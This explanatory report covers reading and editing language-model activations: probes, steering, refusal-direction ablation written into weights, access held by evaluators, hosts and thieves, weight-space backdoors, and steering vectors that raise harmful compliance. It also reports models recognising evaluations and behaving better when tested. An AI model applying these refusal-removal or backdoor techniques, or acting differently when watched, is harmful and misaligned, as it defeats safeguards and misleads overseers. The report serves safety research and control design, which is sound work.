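# Access to a Language Model's Activations and the Design of Runtime Safety Controls

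## Activations, internal edits and runtime controls

A large language model takes in text and predicts what comes next. To do this, it computes a very large number of intermediate values, called activations. Whoever runs the model can read these values while it works, or change them partway through so that the model continues from the changed values. Either ability is called activation access. Developers use it to monitor a model, for example by flagging conversations that look like misuse, and to change its behaviour without retraining it. Attackers can use the same access to switch off a model's refusals.

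### How a transformer processes text

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) describes the transformer as the standard architecture for building large language models. A transformer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then looks up each token in a table called the embedding matrix to get a vector, which is a list of numbers. The list has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

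The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between tokens, so that the vector for "it" can pick up something from the vector for the noun it refers to. The other part, a small network known as an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), works on each token's vector separately. Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes something from it and adds the result back in:

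after attention: x′ = x + Attn(x)

after the MLP: x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

After the last layer, one more matrix turns the final vector into a probability for every possible next token. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

The running vector for each token is called the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) explain in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that it is the sum of the original embedding and everything the layers have added so far, and that it does no processing of its own. Information that one layer adds therefore stays available to all later layers unless one of them removes it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components remove information by reading it and writing its negative back into the stream. An edit made at layer 20 becomes input to the later layers, so its effect on the output depends on what they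 do with it.

A language model's weights are the numbers in its matrices. Training sets them, and they stay the same from one conversation to the next. The model computes its activations anew for every token it processes.

### Reading activations with a probe

The simplest tool for reading is a linear probe, a small classifier that takes an activation h and outputs a score:

score = w·h + b

The dot product w·h multiplies the matching entries of two vectors and adds the results. Suppose an activation has only two numbers, h = (3, 4), and the probe has w = (1, 0) and b = −2. The score is w·h + b = 3·1 + 4·0 − 2 = 1. If the developer has set the alarm threshold at zero, this activation triggers the alarm. The developer collects activations from labelled examples, such as conversations with and without misuse, and fits w and b so that the score separates the two groups.

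A reading can also be a projection, which measures how far an activation lies along a chosen direction. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured projections onto a direction that tracks how closely a model keeps to its default assistant character. In long simulated conversations, the projection stayed in the normal range when the topic was coding or writing, but fell when the user talked about emotional troubles or pressed the model about its own nature. Low projections were moderately correlated with harmful answers on the next turn, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52.

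Reading activations does not change the model's computation, so a bad probe does no direct damage to the text. But a good score does not prove that the direction the probe reads causes anything, because a probe can detect a value that merely accompanies misuse. Changing that value may then have no effect, and testing this requires editing the activations.

### Three ways of writing

Steering adds a chosen vector v to the activation, multiplied by a strength α:

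h → h + αv

With h = (3, 4), v = (0, 1) and α = 2, the result is (3, 6). *FaithSteer-BENCH* (Ding, Hu and colleagues, 2026) traces the method through papers from 2023 and 2024, such as Activation Addition, Inference-Time Intervention and Contrastive Activation Addition.

Papers apply the formula differently, so their strength values are not directly comparable. *Steering Awareness* (2025) leaves each vector at its original length and adds it only at the last token of the prompt, about two-thirds of the way up the model. In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) scale v to length one, set α to between 0.75 and 2 times the average size of an activation at that layer, and steer at nearly every token.

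Stronger steering can also make a model's answers less coherent. In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) varied the steering strength α on two mid-sized open models and measured each model's leaning towards the target concept and its ability to give a coherent answer to the task. The leaning grew roughly in proportion to α at first and then flattened out. Coherence was best near α = 0 and declined as the push got stronger in either direction. Their explanation is that a large push moves the activation out of the region that training prepared the later layers to handle.

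Directional ablation removes whatever part of the activation lies along a direction d, where d has length one:

h → h − (h·d)d

For h = (3, 4) and d = (1, 0), the dot product is 3, so subtracting 3·(1, 0) from h leaves (0, 4). The second number is unchanged, and there is no strength to tune. A probe that reads along d would now return only its constant b, whatever the text.

Subtracting a direction from the activations at one layer is usually not enough, because later layers can write it back. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, therefore repeat the subtraction after every attention and MLP step, at every token. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) does much the same, taking a direction from layer 40 and projecting it out at all 80 layers of a model. The number of responses the paper counts as derailed fell from 21 of 50 to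 9 of 50, and from 23 to 5 when the training and test items were swapped. As a control, ablating a random direction changed the wording of 42 of 50 completions in the first run but preserved the behaviour, so the effect came from the particular direction and not from disturbance in general. Some responses still derailed, which suggests that the direction was not the whole cause.

Activation capping is a conditional edit. It leaves h alone as long as its position along a direction v stays in a set range, and otherwise moves it back to the edge. Lu and colleagues write the version with a lower limit τ as

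h → h − v·min(h·v − τ, 0)

where v again has length one, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) specifies. Take h = (3, 4) and v = (1, 0). If τ = 2, the position along v is 3, which is above the limit, and nothing happens. If τ = 5, the activation falls short by 2, and the formula lifts it to (5, 4). Replacing "min" with "max" turns the floor into a ceiling: with τ = 2 the activation would then come down to (2, 4).

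The hard part is choosing τ. Lu and colleagues looked at the projections of 912,000 sample responses, some from the model in its normal character and some from the model playing other roles. Setting the limit at the 25th percentile of these projections gave the best balance of safety and capability, though they had to cap several neighbouring layers at once before it helped much. That percentile is close to the average for ordinary assistant replies, so the cap probably acts on a fair share of normal text too, not only in rare cases as the word "conditional" might suggest. The best settings cut harmful responses to one family of jailbreaks by nearly 60% with no loss on the capability tests.

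### Where the directions come from

All three edits need a direction, which most researchers find by comparing two sets of texts that differ in the property of interest. They run the model on both sets, average the activations for each, and subtract one average from the other. If the averages are (3, 4) and (1, 4), the difference is (2, 0), and dividing it by its length gives the direction (1, 0).

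Arditi and colleagues used 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions to get one candidate vector for every combination of layer and token position after the instruction. They tested each candidate on held-out instructions, looking for one whose addition caused refusals and whose removal stopped them while barely changing the model's predictions on harmless requests. *Steering Awareness* contrasts the prompt "Tell me about [concept]" with 152 neutral words. For the Assistant Axis, Lu and colleagues had the models play 275 characters, from consultants to ghosts, and subtracted the average of those activations from the average for the default assistant.

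Choosing which tokens to average over is harder for models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, built one version of the refusal direction from the end of the prompt and another from the whole chain of reasoning. Ablation worked less reliably than on older chat models, and general ability typically dropped by 5–30%. A single direction also separated refusal from everything else less cleanly than it had in those models.

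The other common source is a sparse autoencoder, or SAE. This is a separate network that learns to rebuild a model's activations out of a large stock of features, using only a few at a time. For an activation x it computes

z = TopK(Wₑᵀx), and then x̂ = W_d z

Here z has far more entries than x, but the TopK step sets all except the k largest to zero. Each entry of z is an SAE latent, and many latents respond to a recognisable concept, such as Python programming. The value of such a latent measures how strongly the concept is present in the activations. The matching column of W_d is a direction in the model's activation space, so it can serve as a steering vector. Researchers can train an SAE without contrasting examples, but they then have to work out what each latent stands for.

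The method used to find a steering direction can matter more than the formula that applies it. Ding and colleagues steered Llama 2 7B Chat, an open model from Meta, on a multiple-choice test about hallucination. Steering with a contrast of averages raised the model's score from 0.58 to 0.84. Steering with a vector from principal component analysis, which looks for the directions along which the data vary most, lowered it to 0.28.

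### Writing the same edit into the weights

An edit made while the model runs can often become a permanent change to the weights. Suppose a matrix W produces the activation from some input x, so that h = Wx. Ablating d then gives

h − (h·d)d = Wx − ddᵀWx = (I − ddᵀ)Wx

where I is the identity matrix, which changes nothing, and ddᵀ is the matrix that picks out the part of a vector along d. Someone who replaces W with (I − ddᵀ)W gets the ablated activation automatically, with no extra step at run time. For a concrete case, let W have the rows (1, 1) and (0, 2), and let x = (1, 2). Then Wx = (3, 4). With d = (1, 0), the replacement simply wipes the first row of W, and the new matrix turns the same x into (0, 4).

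In a real model, many components write to the residual stream, and the weight edit matches runtime ablation exactly only if it covers all of them. Suppose one matrix writes (3, 4) and another writes (2, 1), for a sum of (5, 5). Runtime ablation of the sum gives (0, 5). Editing only the first matrix gives (0, 4) + (2, 1) = (2, 5), which still has a component along d. According to Arditi and colleagues, the edit must cover the embedding matrix, the positional embedding matrix if the model has one, the output matrices of every attention and MLP step, and any constant terms (biases) added along with them. In a mixture-of-experts model, where each layer holds several alternative MLPs, it must cover the output matrix of each expert. Once all of these are edited, the stream has no component along d, and the two forms of ablation give identical results.

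Steering is easier to convert because, as Xu and colleagues note, adding a fixed αv to a layer's output is the same as adding αv to that layer's bias. This holds only when the steering applies at every token, since a bias cannot apply to only the last token of a prompt. Capping cannot be converted this way because it depends on a test of each activation, which a fixed matrix or bias cannot perform.

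Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts the weights through further training rather than by hand. In *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026) show that small weight changes and small activation edits have nearly the same effect, provided the edit is made in the right place. An edit to an MLP's input does not reproduce the effect of changing the MLP's last matrix. An edit to the MLP's output does, but in the model they measured, this output was only 40–70% of the size of the layer's full output. They therefore edit the whole stream at the end of each layer. On average, their trained edits came within 0.2–0.9% of the accuracy of full fine-tuning while adjusting 0.04% as many parameters. The two methods are not fully equivalent, because fine-tuning an MLP can change what it adds to the stream without changing the rest, whereas an edit at the end of the layer changes both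 together.

A safety rule that covered only activations would be easy to get around. Anyone with the weights can save an ablated copy and share it, and the next user needs no special software to run it. The term "internal edit" therefore covers both changes to activations during a run and equivalent changes to the weights.

### Trained-in safety and runtime layers

Developers can put safeguards in two broad places, one of which is the model's weights. After a model has learned to predict text, the developer trains it further on selected conversations and on human or automated feedback, until it usually helps with ordinary requests and declines dangerous ones. Every copy of the weights carries this behaviour without anyone turning it on. However, Lu and colleagues conclude that this training steers a model towards its assistant character but ties it there only loosely.

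The alternative is a runtime layer, a control that acts while the model is in use. It can sit outside the model, like a classifier that screens the text of prompts and answers, or inside it, like a probe on the activations, a steering rule or a cap. A developer can retune a threshold in an afternoon, much faster than retraining the model. But the layer protects only while whoever runs the model keeps it on, and its settings may not carry over to new conditions. When Ding and colleagues fixed the steering strength in advance and then changed the role described in the prompt, the control score of their best-known method on the hallucination test fell from 0.78 to 0.67 for Llama 2 7B Chat.

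Runtime controls that edit activations face a further difficulty, because a model whose refusals survive an attacker's ablation may also barely respond to its own operator's cap. Resistance is the degree to which a model's behaviour stays the same despite an edit. Should developers build models that resist internal edits, yield to them, or resist only unauthorised ones? And if a model's later layers offset part of an edit, how can a runtime control that relies on such edits still work? Both answers depend heavily on who can make an edit.

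## Who can read and change a model's activations

Activation access comes in degrees, and the answers to four questions describe most cases. Can the holder read activations while the model runs? Can the holder change them? Is the access limited, for example to a menu of permitted edits or a fixed number of queries? Can the holder switch off the controls around the model, such as a classifier that screens its answers? Someone who can neither read nor change activations has no activation access, even if they can switch off the controls.

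Limits on access matter because finding a direction to edit along takes many runs of the model. A user limited to fifty queries could not repeat Arditi and colleagues' search for a refusal direction. If users can only choose from ten ready-made steering vectors, they cannot add their own.

Permission to switch off safety controls is separate from permission to read or change activations. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, list what a developer can let outside testers do. Even at their lowest level of access, where testers see only text, the list includes turning off the classifiers that screen prompts and answers. Conversely, a steering interface can let customers change activations while the provider's filters stay on.

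A customer with prompt access sends text and gets text back. A customer with fine-tuning access sends training examples, which the provider's servers use to compute new weights. The customer cannot see the activations or choose a direction in which to change them, but the new weights change the activations in every later run. Fine-tuning can therefore amount to an internal edit without activation access.

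Anyone who has a model's weights and the hardware to run them can read or overwrite any activation, as often as they like, and leave out every external control. Activation access through someone else's server does not include the weights, but Charnock and colleagues warn that it makes them easier to reconstruct, especially if the tester also sees gradients, which measure how a small change in each weight would change the result.

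### Why a prompt does not count as writing

Prompting changes a model's activations, since the model computes them from the text, but it doesn't count as write access. If it did, every chatbot user would have write access and the term would be useless. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) helps distinguish prompting from steering, which changes activations directly. It proves that, under certain assumptions, steering almost always puts a model into an internal state that no prompt could have produced.

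Let F be the computation that gives the activation at token i from the earlier activations and the current token sᵢ, and let Θ stand for all the weights. Steering with a vector v at strength α then gives

r̃ᵢ = F(r̃₁, …, r̃ᵢ₋₁, sᵢ; Θ) + αv

The earlier activations are also written with a tilde because steering has already shifted them. The question is whether any prompt can produce exactly r̃ᵢ at one of its tokens without steering.

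This is unlikely because the space of activations contains infinitely many points, and prompts can produce only some of them. For example, a toy model with a ten-token vocabulary and prompts of up to three tokens has 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,110 possible prompts, so at most 1,110 activations can ever occur at a given layer. Real models have vastly more possible prompts, but still finitely many.

Counting alone proves nothing about steering, however, because researchers usually compute v from the model's own activations. The sum might land on another reachable point for some systematic reason. To rule this out, Mishra and colleagues take the activation r′ₖ that some other prompt produces and look at the squared distance

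g(Θ) = ‖r′ₖ − r̃ᵢ‖²

which is zero only if the two states match exactly. This distance is a real-analytic function of the weights, meaning that near every point it equals its Taylor series. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. The sine function is a simple example: it is zero at 0, π and 2π, but a number drawn at random between 0 and 10 will hit one of its zeros with probability zero. So it is enough to find a single setting of the weights for which g is not zero, and the paper constructs one. Weights drawn at random then produce a match with probability zero. As there are only countably many prompts to check, the probability that any of them matches is zero as well.

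The paper proves this first for a random v and then for the usual difference of averages, provided each average covers at least two texts. It also considers an adversary who chooses v to make the steered state equal a natural one. The match then almost surely fails at the next token.

The proof assumes that the model's MLPs use smooth functions such as tanh or GELU, that its weights start from an ordinary random draw, and that training consists of a finite number of gradient steps. It relies on earlier work by Nikolaou and colleagues, who showed that different prompts almost surely give different activations and that such training preserves this property. Someone could in theory design starting weights for which the result fails, but Mishra and colleagues know of no such model.

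The theorem's main limitation is that it covers only exact matches. A steered state one billionth away from a natural one counts as unreachable, although later layers would process the two almost identically. The theorem also does not cover rounding, which every real computer does and which could make two slightly different states identical.

Experiments suggest that the gap is usually much larger than a rounding error. Mishra and colleagues steered three small open models away from refusal or towards an "evil" persona, then tried to find a prompt that would produce the resulting activations. Their search tries every token in the vocabulary at the first position until one reproduces the activation, then moves to the next position. It recovered the original prompts from unsteered activations, but with steered activations it failed at the first token for every model and every prompt. When they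 accepted the nearest token at each position instead, they mostly recovered the original prompt, and running it gave the ordinary unsteered answer. The results were the same for a model with weights rounded to four bits.

People care about what a model does, and a prompt may produce the same behaviour as steering from a different internal state. The paper's own results support this. When the prompt opened with 32 or 64 examples of harmful questions with compliant answers, a small Llama model often stopped refusing, even though its activations moved further from the steered ones. A long preamble shifts activations for many reasons, so the growing distance is weak evidence about refusal itself. A very simple text attack was nearly as effective as steering on several models. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, 4% of 572 harmful requests got past refusal with no attack, 93% with the text attack and 99%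 with steering. The paper's caption that no real prompt exhibits "steered model behavior" therefore goes further than the theorem, which concerns internal states only.

Results can also differ sharply between the two kinds of access. The same test included a version of Llama trained to withstand disturbances of its activations. The text attack never worked on it, but steering succeeded on 91% of requests. A steering attack on an open model is therefore poor evidence that users of a closed model can get the same results with text, and a model that withstands text attacks may still be vulnerable to someone who can change its activations.

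A person with write access can set a model's activations directly, or at least change them to values the model would not have computed by itself. Writing a prompt does not count as editing activations under the definition used here, even if it leads to the same answer, because the model still computes the activations from the input.

### The holders

The table applies the questions about reading, writing and controls to nine kinds of holder. "Controls" here means runtime layers around the model, such as filters, probes and logging.

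| Holder | Read | Write | Power to remove controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer staff | Full, within company permissions | Full, within company permissions | Yes, for those who run the service |
| Outside evaluators | From none to full, as the developer grants | Usually none; full at the deepest level | Only if the developer agrees |
| Deployers on their own servers | Full | Full | Yes |
| Deployers using an interface | None, or a menu | None, or a menu | Only over controls they added themselves |
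| Cloud hosts running open models for others | Full | Full | Yes |
| Open-weight users | Full | Full | Yes |
| Thieves of weights | Full | Full | Yes, since they run the model elsewhere |
| Intruders in serving software | Whatever the software exposes | Whatever the software exposes | Often, if the controls run in the same software |
| Suppliers of altered checkpoints | None on the victim's machine | Once, through the weights | Trained-in safeguards only |

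Most rows with full access belong to people who have the weights. The others depend on what somebody else decides to expose.

### Developers and the evaluators they let in

Developer staff can in principle do anything to their own model, although a company can restrict who can access the version that serves customers. These permissions also matter for AI agents inside the company, because an agent with an engineer's credentials can do what the engineer can. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that outside assessors examine these permissions, along with the monitoring of internal agents and the alignment of the models.

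Outside evaluators test a model for dangerous abilities or hidden goals, often before its release. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define it. To help define it, Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels. At AL1, evaluators query the model and see its outputs, sometimes with its written reasoning. At AL2, they also see some of its internals, such as selected activations and the probabilities of possible next tokens, and can fine-tune the model on their own data. At AL3, they can view and change activations, see gradients and fine-tune with their own training objective. Evaluators also get more information at each level about how the developer built and tested the model.

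Each level combines several kinds of access, which can hide differences that matter for internal edits. AL2, for example, covers both an evaluator who only reads activations and one who changes the weights by fine-tuning. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), which came out of Google-supported workshops at RUSI, a London security think tank, keeps the levels but lists read and write access separately. At AL2, an evaluator may read some activations but write only by fine-tuning. Changing activations directly requires AL3. The two frameworks also disagree about who should be able to remove a safety control. Hurel and colleagues count changing safety controls as a form of write access, whereas Charnock and colleagues include switching off classifiers at the lowest level.

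Evaluators usually get only text access, according to Charnock and colleagues, and often not for long. The EU code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, but the outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. Developers worry about leaks, and Hurel and colleagues name seven risks of giving outsiders access, including model theft, manipulation of the model and stolen credentials.

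Evaluators argue that they can no longer learn enough from a model's text alone. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) points to evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested and behave better because of it. Anthropic examined its model Mythos Preview with probes and a tool that turns activations into words, and found unspoken evaluation awareness at a rate of 6.5%. The model put such awareness into words at a rate of only 0.8%, so someone reading only the transcripts would have missed most of the cases. Apollo's business is testing models and it has an interest in deeper access, but these figures come from Anthropic's own tests.

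Apollo Research asks for access to activations by default wherever evaluators have reason to suspect evaluation awareness. It also asks for "steerable endpoints", interfaces through which an evaluator can apply steering vectors that the developer already uses in its own safety tests. Evaluators could then change activations, but only with the vectors the developer provides. The underlying principle is that outside testers should get access equivalent to what the developer's own testers had, unless the developer can show that they don't need it. The EU code currently favors in-house evaluators, for whom it counts activations and gradients as part of adequate access where appropriate.

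*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes a technical compromise that might ease the worry about leaks. The tests would run on hardware that protects the model while it is in use, and evaluators would have an interface that returns internal signals but not the raw parameters. A filter would further limit what leaves the system. Evaluators would again have limited read access, and the proposal's security depends on how much of the model a patient evaluator could reconstruct from the permitted signals.

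In September 2026 the heads of several AI companies promised to let outside evaluators work inside the companies with access like an employee's (Apollo Research, *Principles for Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including Apollo. Apollo is sending six people for four months under "scoped rules of access", according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of partners but judges that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged. Even employee-level access might not let evaluators change a model's activations, because a company need not let every employee edit a model's internals.

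All of this access depends on the developer's consent. In September, Ticong (2026) reported in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Anthropic had declined to let the UK's AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, although the institute had worked with the company before. An evaluator can lose all the access listed in the table from one model to the next.

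### Steering as a product

A business that uses a closed model through its developer's interface normally sends prompts and receives text, and may also fine-tune the model. For a while it seemed that businesses might also be able to steer these models. In 2024 Anthropic offered selected developers a trial Steering API, which let them strengthen a subset of Claude's internal features. Anthropic gave them documentation and sample code, and required them to share their projects and give feedback. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that Anthropic did not intend the trial for production use and reserved the right to change or end it at any time.

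Goodfire, an interpretability company, built a product around the idea. *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering*, its November 2024 post, describes customers turning SAE features up or down. For example, they could adjust a conciseness feature by degrees instead of writing a prompt for a shorter answer. The product also supported conditions, so that a customer-service agent could, for instance, offer bigger discounts when the model detected an angry customer. By February 2026 Goodfire had withdrawn both the demonstration and the API.

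Goodfire gives no reason in its notice, so the withdrawal does not show that steering interfaces are unsafe or that nobody wanted one. But one benefit Goodfire listed in its original pitch is a reason for caution, because it was getting a model to engage in ways it had previously been unwilling to. A menu keeps customers from inventing their own edits, but it protects a safeguard only if someone has checked how each edit on the menu affects that safeguard.

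### Serving software on a deployer's own machines

A deployer that runs an open model on its own servers has the weights, so nobody can refuse it access to the activations, but getting at them can still be awkward. Companies that serve many users run their models in an inference engine, a program that groups requests and runs them as fast as it can on the graphics processors. vLLM is a popular open-source engine. Part of the speed comes from fixing the sequence of operations in advance and not storing intermediate values that the next step doesn't need, which leaves few points where an outside program can access the activations.

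Descriptions differ on how much access the engines give to a model's internals. In *vLLM Hook v1*, Ko, Fang and colleagues (2026) write that plain vLLM supports neither reading nor changing important internal states. In *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference*, Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) write that vLLM offers limited ways to extract them, and that the standard tools of Hugging Face, the main library for running open models, return a few internals such as hidden states. Both groups built additions because they found the existing access too narrow or too slow.

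vLLM Hook is a plug-in from IBM. The operator writes a configuration file that names the model, the layers of interest and what to do there. In what its makers call passive programming, the plug-in copies activations while the model generates text as usual. A separate component can then turn the copies into a score. One example reads the last token of an agent's prompt and estimates, before the agent acts, whether its next step will follow an instruction that an attacker planted in a tool's output. In active programming, the plug-in adds a steering vector at the chosen layers during generation. The file sets the method, the strength, the layers and the location of the vector, and a single request can override these settings.

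That last convenience extends write access to more people. An operator who passes such settings through from customers' requests without checking them lets those customers steer the model. Any employee who can edit the configuration file can also change the model's behaviour, without touching the weights and possibly without the review that a new model version would get.

OrigaMI, a system from the Technion in Israel, organises the same powers more formally. In *ORIGAMI*, Blum, Silberstein and David (2026) surveyed 20 published methods and concluded that four properties describe how each one connects to a model: whether it reads, writes or writes only under a condition; what that condition is; which part of a layer it accesses; and in which layers. In their running example, a conditional refusal, the program compares the activation at layer 12 with a condition vector and, if the similarity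 exceeds a threshold, adds a refusal vector at layers 15 to 23. The software rejects any program that doesn't run the test at an earlier layer than the edit.

Each such program has an identity, and the server chooses which ones to run for each request. One customer's request can pass through a misuse probe and a steering rule while another's passes through neither. Blum and colleagues ran ten programs on four models inside vLLM with negligible slowdown, whereas older research tools had up to a hundred times as much overhead. Some of the demand comes from the largest developers. Google uses misuse probes in its Gemini service, and Anthropic has tested a series of increasingly elaborate probes on real traffic, where only suspicious requests reach the later probes.

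Reading activations also no longer slows a model much. Yu and colleagues' DMI-Lib copies activations into a separate buffer so that the model doesn't have to wait for them. It slowed offline processing by 0.4–6.8% and online serving by about 6%. At most capture points, the model's output stayed bit-for-bit identical. Capturing certain values inside the attention step changed the output slightly in 16-bit arithmetic, because it prevents the compiler from merging neighbouring operations. Deployers who require exactly reproducible output therefore need to check the capture points they use.

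Many businesses that use an open model send their prompts to a cloud host instead of running the model themselves. The host has the weights and the engine, so it has full access to the activations. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that one host, Fireworks, processes over 40 trillion tokens a day. That is twice what OpenAI's API handled at the end of March. A host could add a steering vector or drop a filter, and its customers would see only the output text. They get no more access to activations than they would with a closed model, unless the host chooses to provide it.

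### Open-weight models in late 2026

How much these powers matter depends on the quality of the models anyone can download. As of early December 2026, the strongest is Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot published on November 4. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on an index that combines many tests. On December 3, Kimi was 93 days behind Claude Fable 5.1, the first such model to reach Kimi's score of 337. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

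The lag has not shrunk steadily. At release it was 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 in the summer of 2026 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. In a separate report, Mozilla estimated that Chinese open models were about four months behind American closed ones, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. These figures compare only public models, and Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Developers can still plan on the assumption that, within three to six months, people outside anyone's control will be able to edit a model about as capable as today's best public one.

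Fewer people can run these models than can download them. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte per parameter, the weights alone need 1.5 terabytes of memory, or nineteen graphics processors with 80 gigabytes each. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026) concludes that the risk of misuse at the frontier is concentrated among well-resourced actors. The hardware requirement excludes fewer groups than these figures suggest, because groups can rent machines and smaller models keep improving.

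Once a model's weights are public, the original developer can no longer restrict who uses it, watch for abuse or roll back a bad version, as Tse and colleagues explain. The developer can publish a corrected version, but the fix works only where people choose to install it. A company can open a closed model at any time but cannot reverse that decision. The framework comes from Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, and Z.AI. Its acknowledgement of these losses has some credibility because Z.AI publishes open models itself.

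### Thieves, intruders and suppliers

A thief who copies a closed model's weights gets the same activation access as an open-weight user, and likewise needs hardware to run the model. The external filters stay on the developer's servers, as do any probes and steering rules the thief doesn't also copy. Only the behaviour trained into the weights comes with the copy, and Arditi and colleagues' work on refusal shows how little effort it can take to remove that.

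An intruder who controls the serving software can read and change a model's activations without stealing its weights. If the engine has a plug-in like vLLM Hook, the intruder could change the settings that determine what it reads and writes. The same software that lets an operator switch on a steering rule for one request also lets an intruder switch off a probe. User complaints and the operator's logs may reveal this tampering because the engine still serves real users, whereas a stolen model runs out of the developer's sight.

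Suppliers of altered checkpoints edit the model before the victim has it. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights, and many people download theirs from public registries where anyone can upload one. In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, Tanveer (2026) tested how small a harmful change can be by altering about 5,600 of Phi-2's 2.78 billion parameters (0.0002%), which took under six minutes. In a test run with a chosen trigger in the input, the altered model produced a short marker text, although the text around a trigger can affect whether it works. On eight ordinary reference prompts, the most likely next token was unchanged at every position checked.

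The demonstration used only eight prompts, and it produced a harmless marker rather than getting an agent to carry out an attacker's command. In separate experiments, Tanveer got models to produce text in the format of a tool request, but whether such a request does any damage depends on the permissions of the software around the model. The supplier also has to choose the edit in advance, without seeing the victim's activations. But the victim, despite having full access to the model, may not know that someone else used that access first. A checksum can confirm only that the file is the one the supplier published, which may be the altered one.

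## How well-meant edits can weaken safeguards

Deployers usually steer a model for ordinary reasons, such as to get shorter answers, fewer needless refusals or JSON output. These edits can also change how the model responds to harmful requests. The effect is sometimes large and varies greatly between steering vectors.

### Random vectors and harmless concepts

Korznikov and colleagues first added vectors in random directions to the activations of open models from the Llama, Qwen and Falcon families (3 to 70 billion parameters). They sent the models the 100 harmful requests in the JailbreakBench benchmark, and a separate language model judged the answers, counting nonsense as safe. In the February 2026 revision of the paper, random steering raised compliance from 0% to between 1% and 13%, depending on the model and the request. The ICLR 2026 abstract gives the same range, while earlier accounts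 of the work gave 2–27%.

To see which settings mattered, the researchers tested 1,000 random vectors on a single request for bomb-making instructions. Falcon3 7B complied most often, 3% of the time, when the added vector was 0.75 times the average size of an activation. Larger vectors made its answers incoherent. Llama 3.1 8B complied up to 18% of the time, but only at 2.0 times the average size. Edits to its middle layers, especially layer 16, weakened its safeguards much more than edits to its late layers.

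For the full set of requests, they chose strengths that barely affected the models' general abilities. At a strength of 0.75, Llama's accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell by less than 1%. With random vectors at the middle layer, Llama complied with 4.6% of the harmful requests, and Qwen2.5 7B, at a strength of 0.5, complied with 3.8%. The rates differed widely by subject. Llama complied with 13% of requests about fraud and deception but only 0.1% of those for sexual content.

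They then steered Llama with 1,000 SAE latents and got the same compliance rate as with random vectors, 4.6%. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the latents came from layer 19 and the random vectors were added at the middle of the model. On the single request, with the same layer and strength, the latents raised compliance by 1–4 percentage points more than random vectors did.

Of the 1,000 latents, 817 broke at least one refusal and 353 broke at least five, though even the worst broke only 35 of 100. The most harmful latents had labels such as "brand identity" and "providing a list of options", which would not worry anyone reviewing a list of permitted edits. A latent that broke the refusal of one request usually did not break the refusal of a request from another category.

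Korznikov and colleagues also tried the "brand identity" latent in Goodfire's steering product, using the default settings. The steered model wrote a scam email after a note promising not to, and it presented other harmful answers as fiction. Goodfire had chosen the steering strength, so the result does not depend on the researchers picking an unusually high one.

### Steering for helpfulness and format

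Most deployers will never add a random vector to their model. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) studied a more realistic setup, in which a developer builds a vector from harmless data and applies it to every conversation. The attacker can only send text and cannot control the steering. The researchers tested Llama 2 7B Chat, Llama 3 8B Instruct and Gemma 7B.

Xiong and colleagues built the first vector to make the models more helpful. They paired each of 100 harmless instructions with a refusing and a complying answer, found the main direction that separated the two kinds of answer, and steered the models towards compliance. Gemma's refusal rate on harmless requests fell from 18% to 1%, and Llama 3's fell from 2% to 0%. But Llama 3's rate of harmful answers on HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests, rose from 2% to 38.5%.

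Although every instruction used to create this vector was harmless, the vector is a refusal direction in reverse, so the damage is not surprising. Deliberate refusal removal works in much the same way.

The JSON vector is a better test because it has no obvious connection with refusal. Xiong and colleagues built it from 400 prompts by comparing the activations with and without a request for JSON. They set its strength separately for each activation, so that each one moved to the average position of real JSON prompts along the vector. The share of valid JSON rose from 61% to 74% for Llama 2 and from 69% to 81% for Gemma. The share of plain HarmBench requests that Llama 2 answered harmfully rose from 0% to 11.5%.

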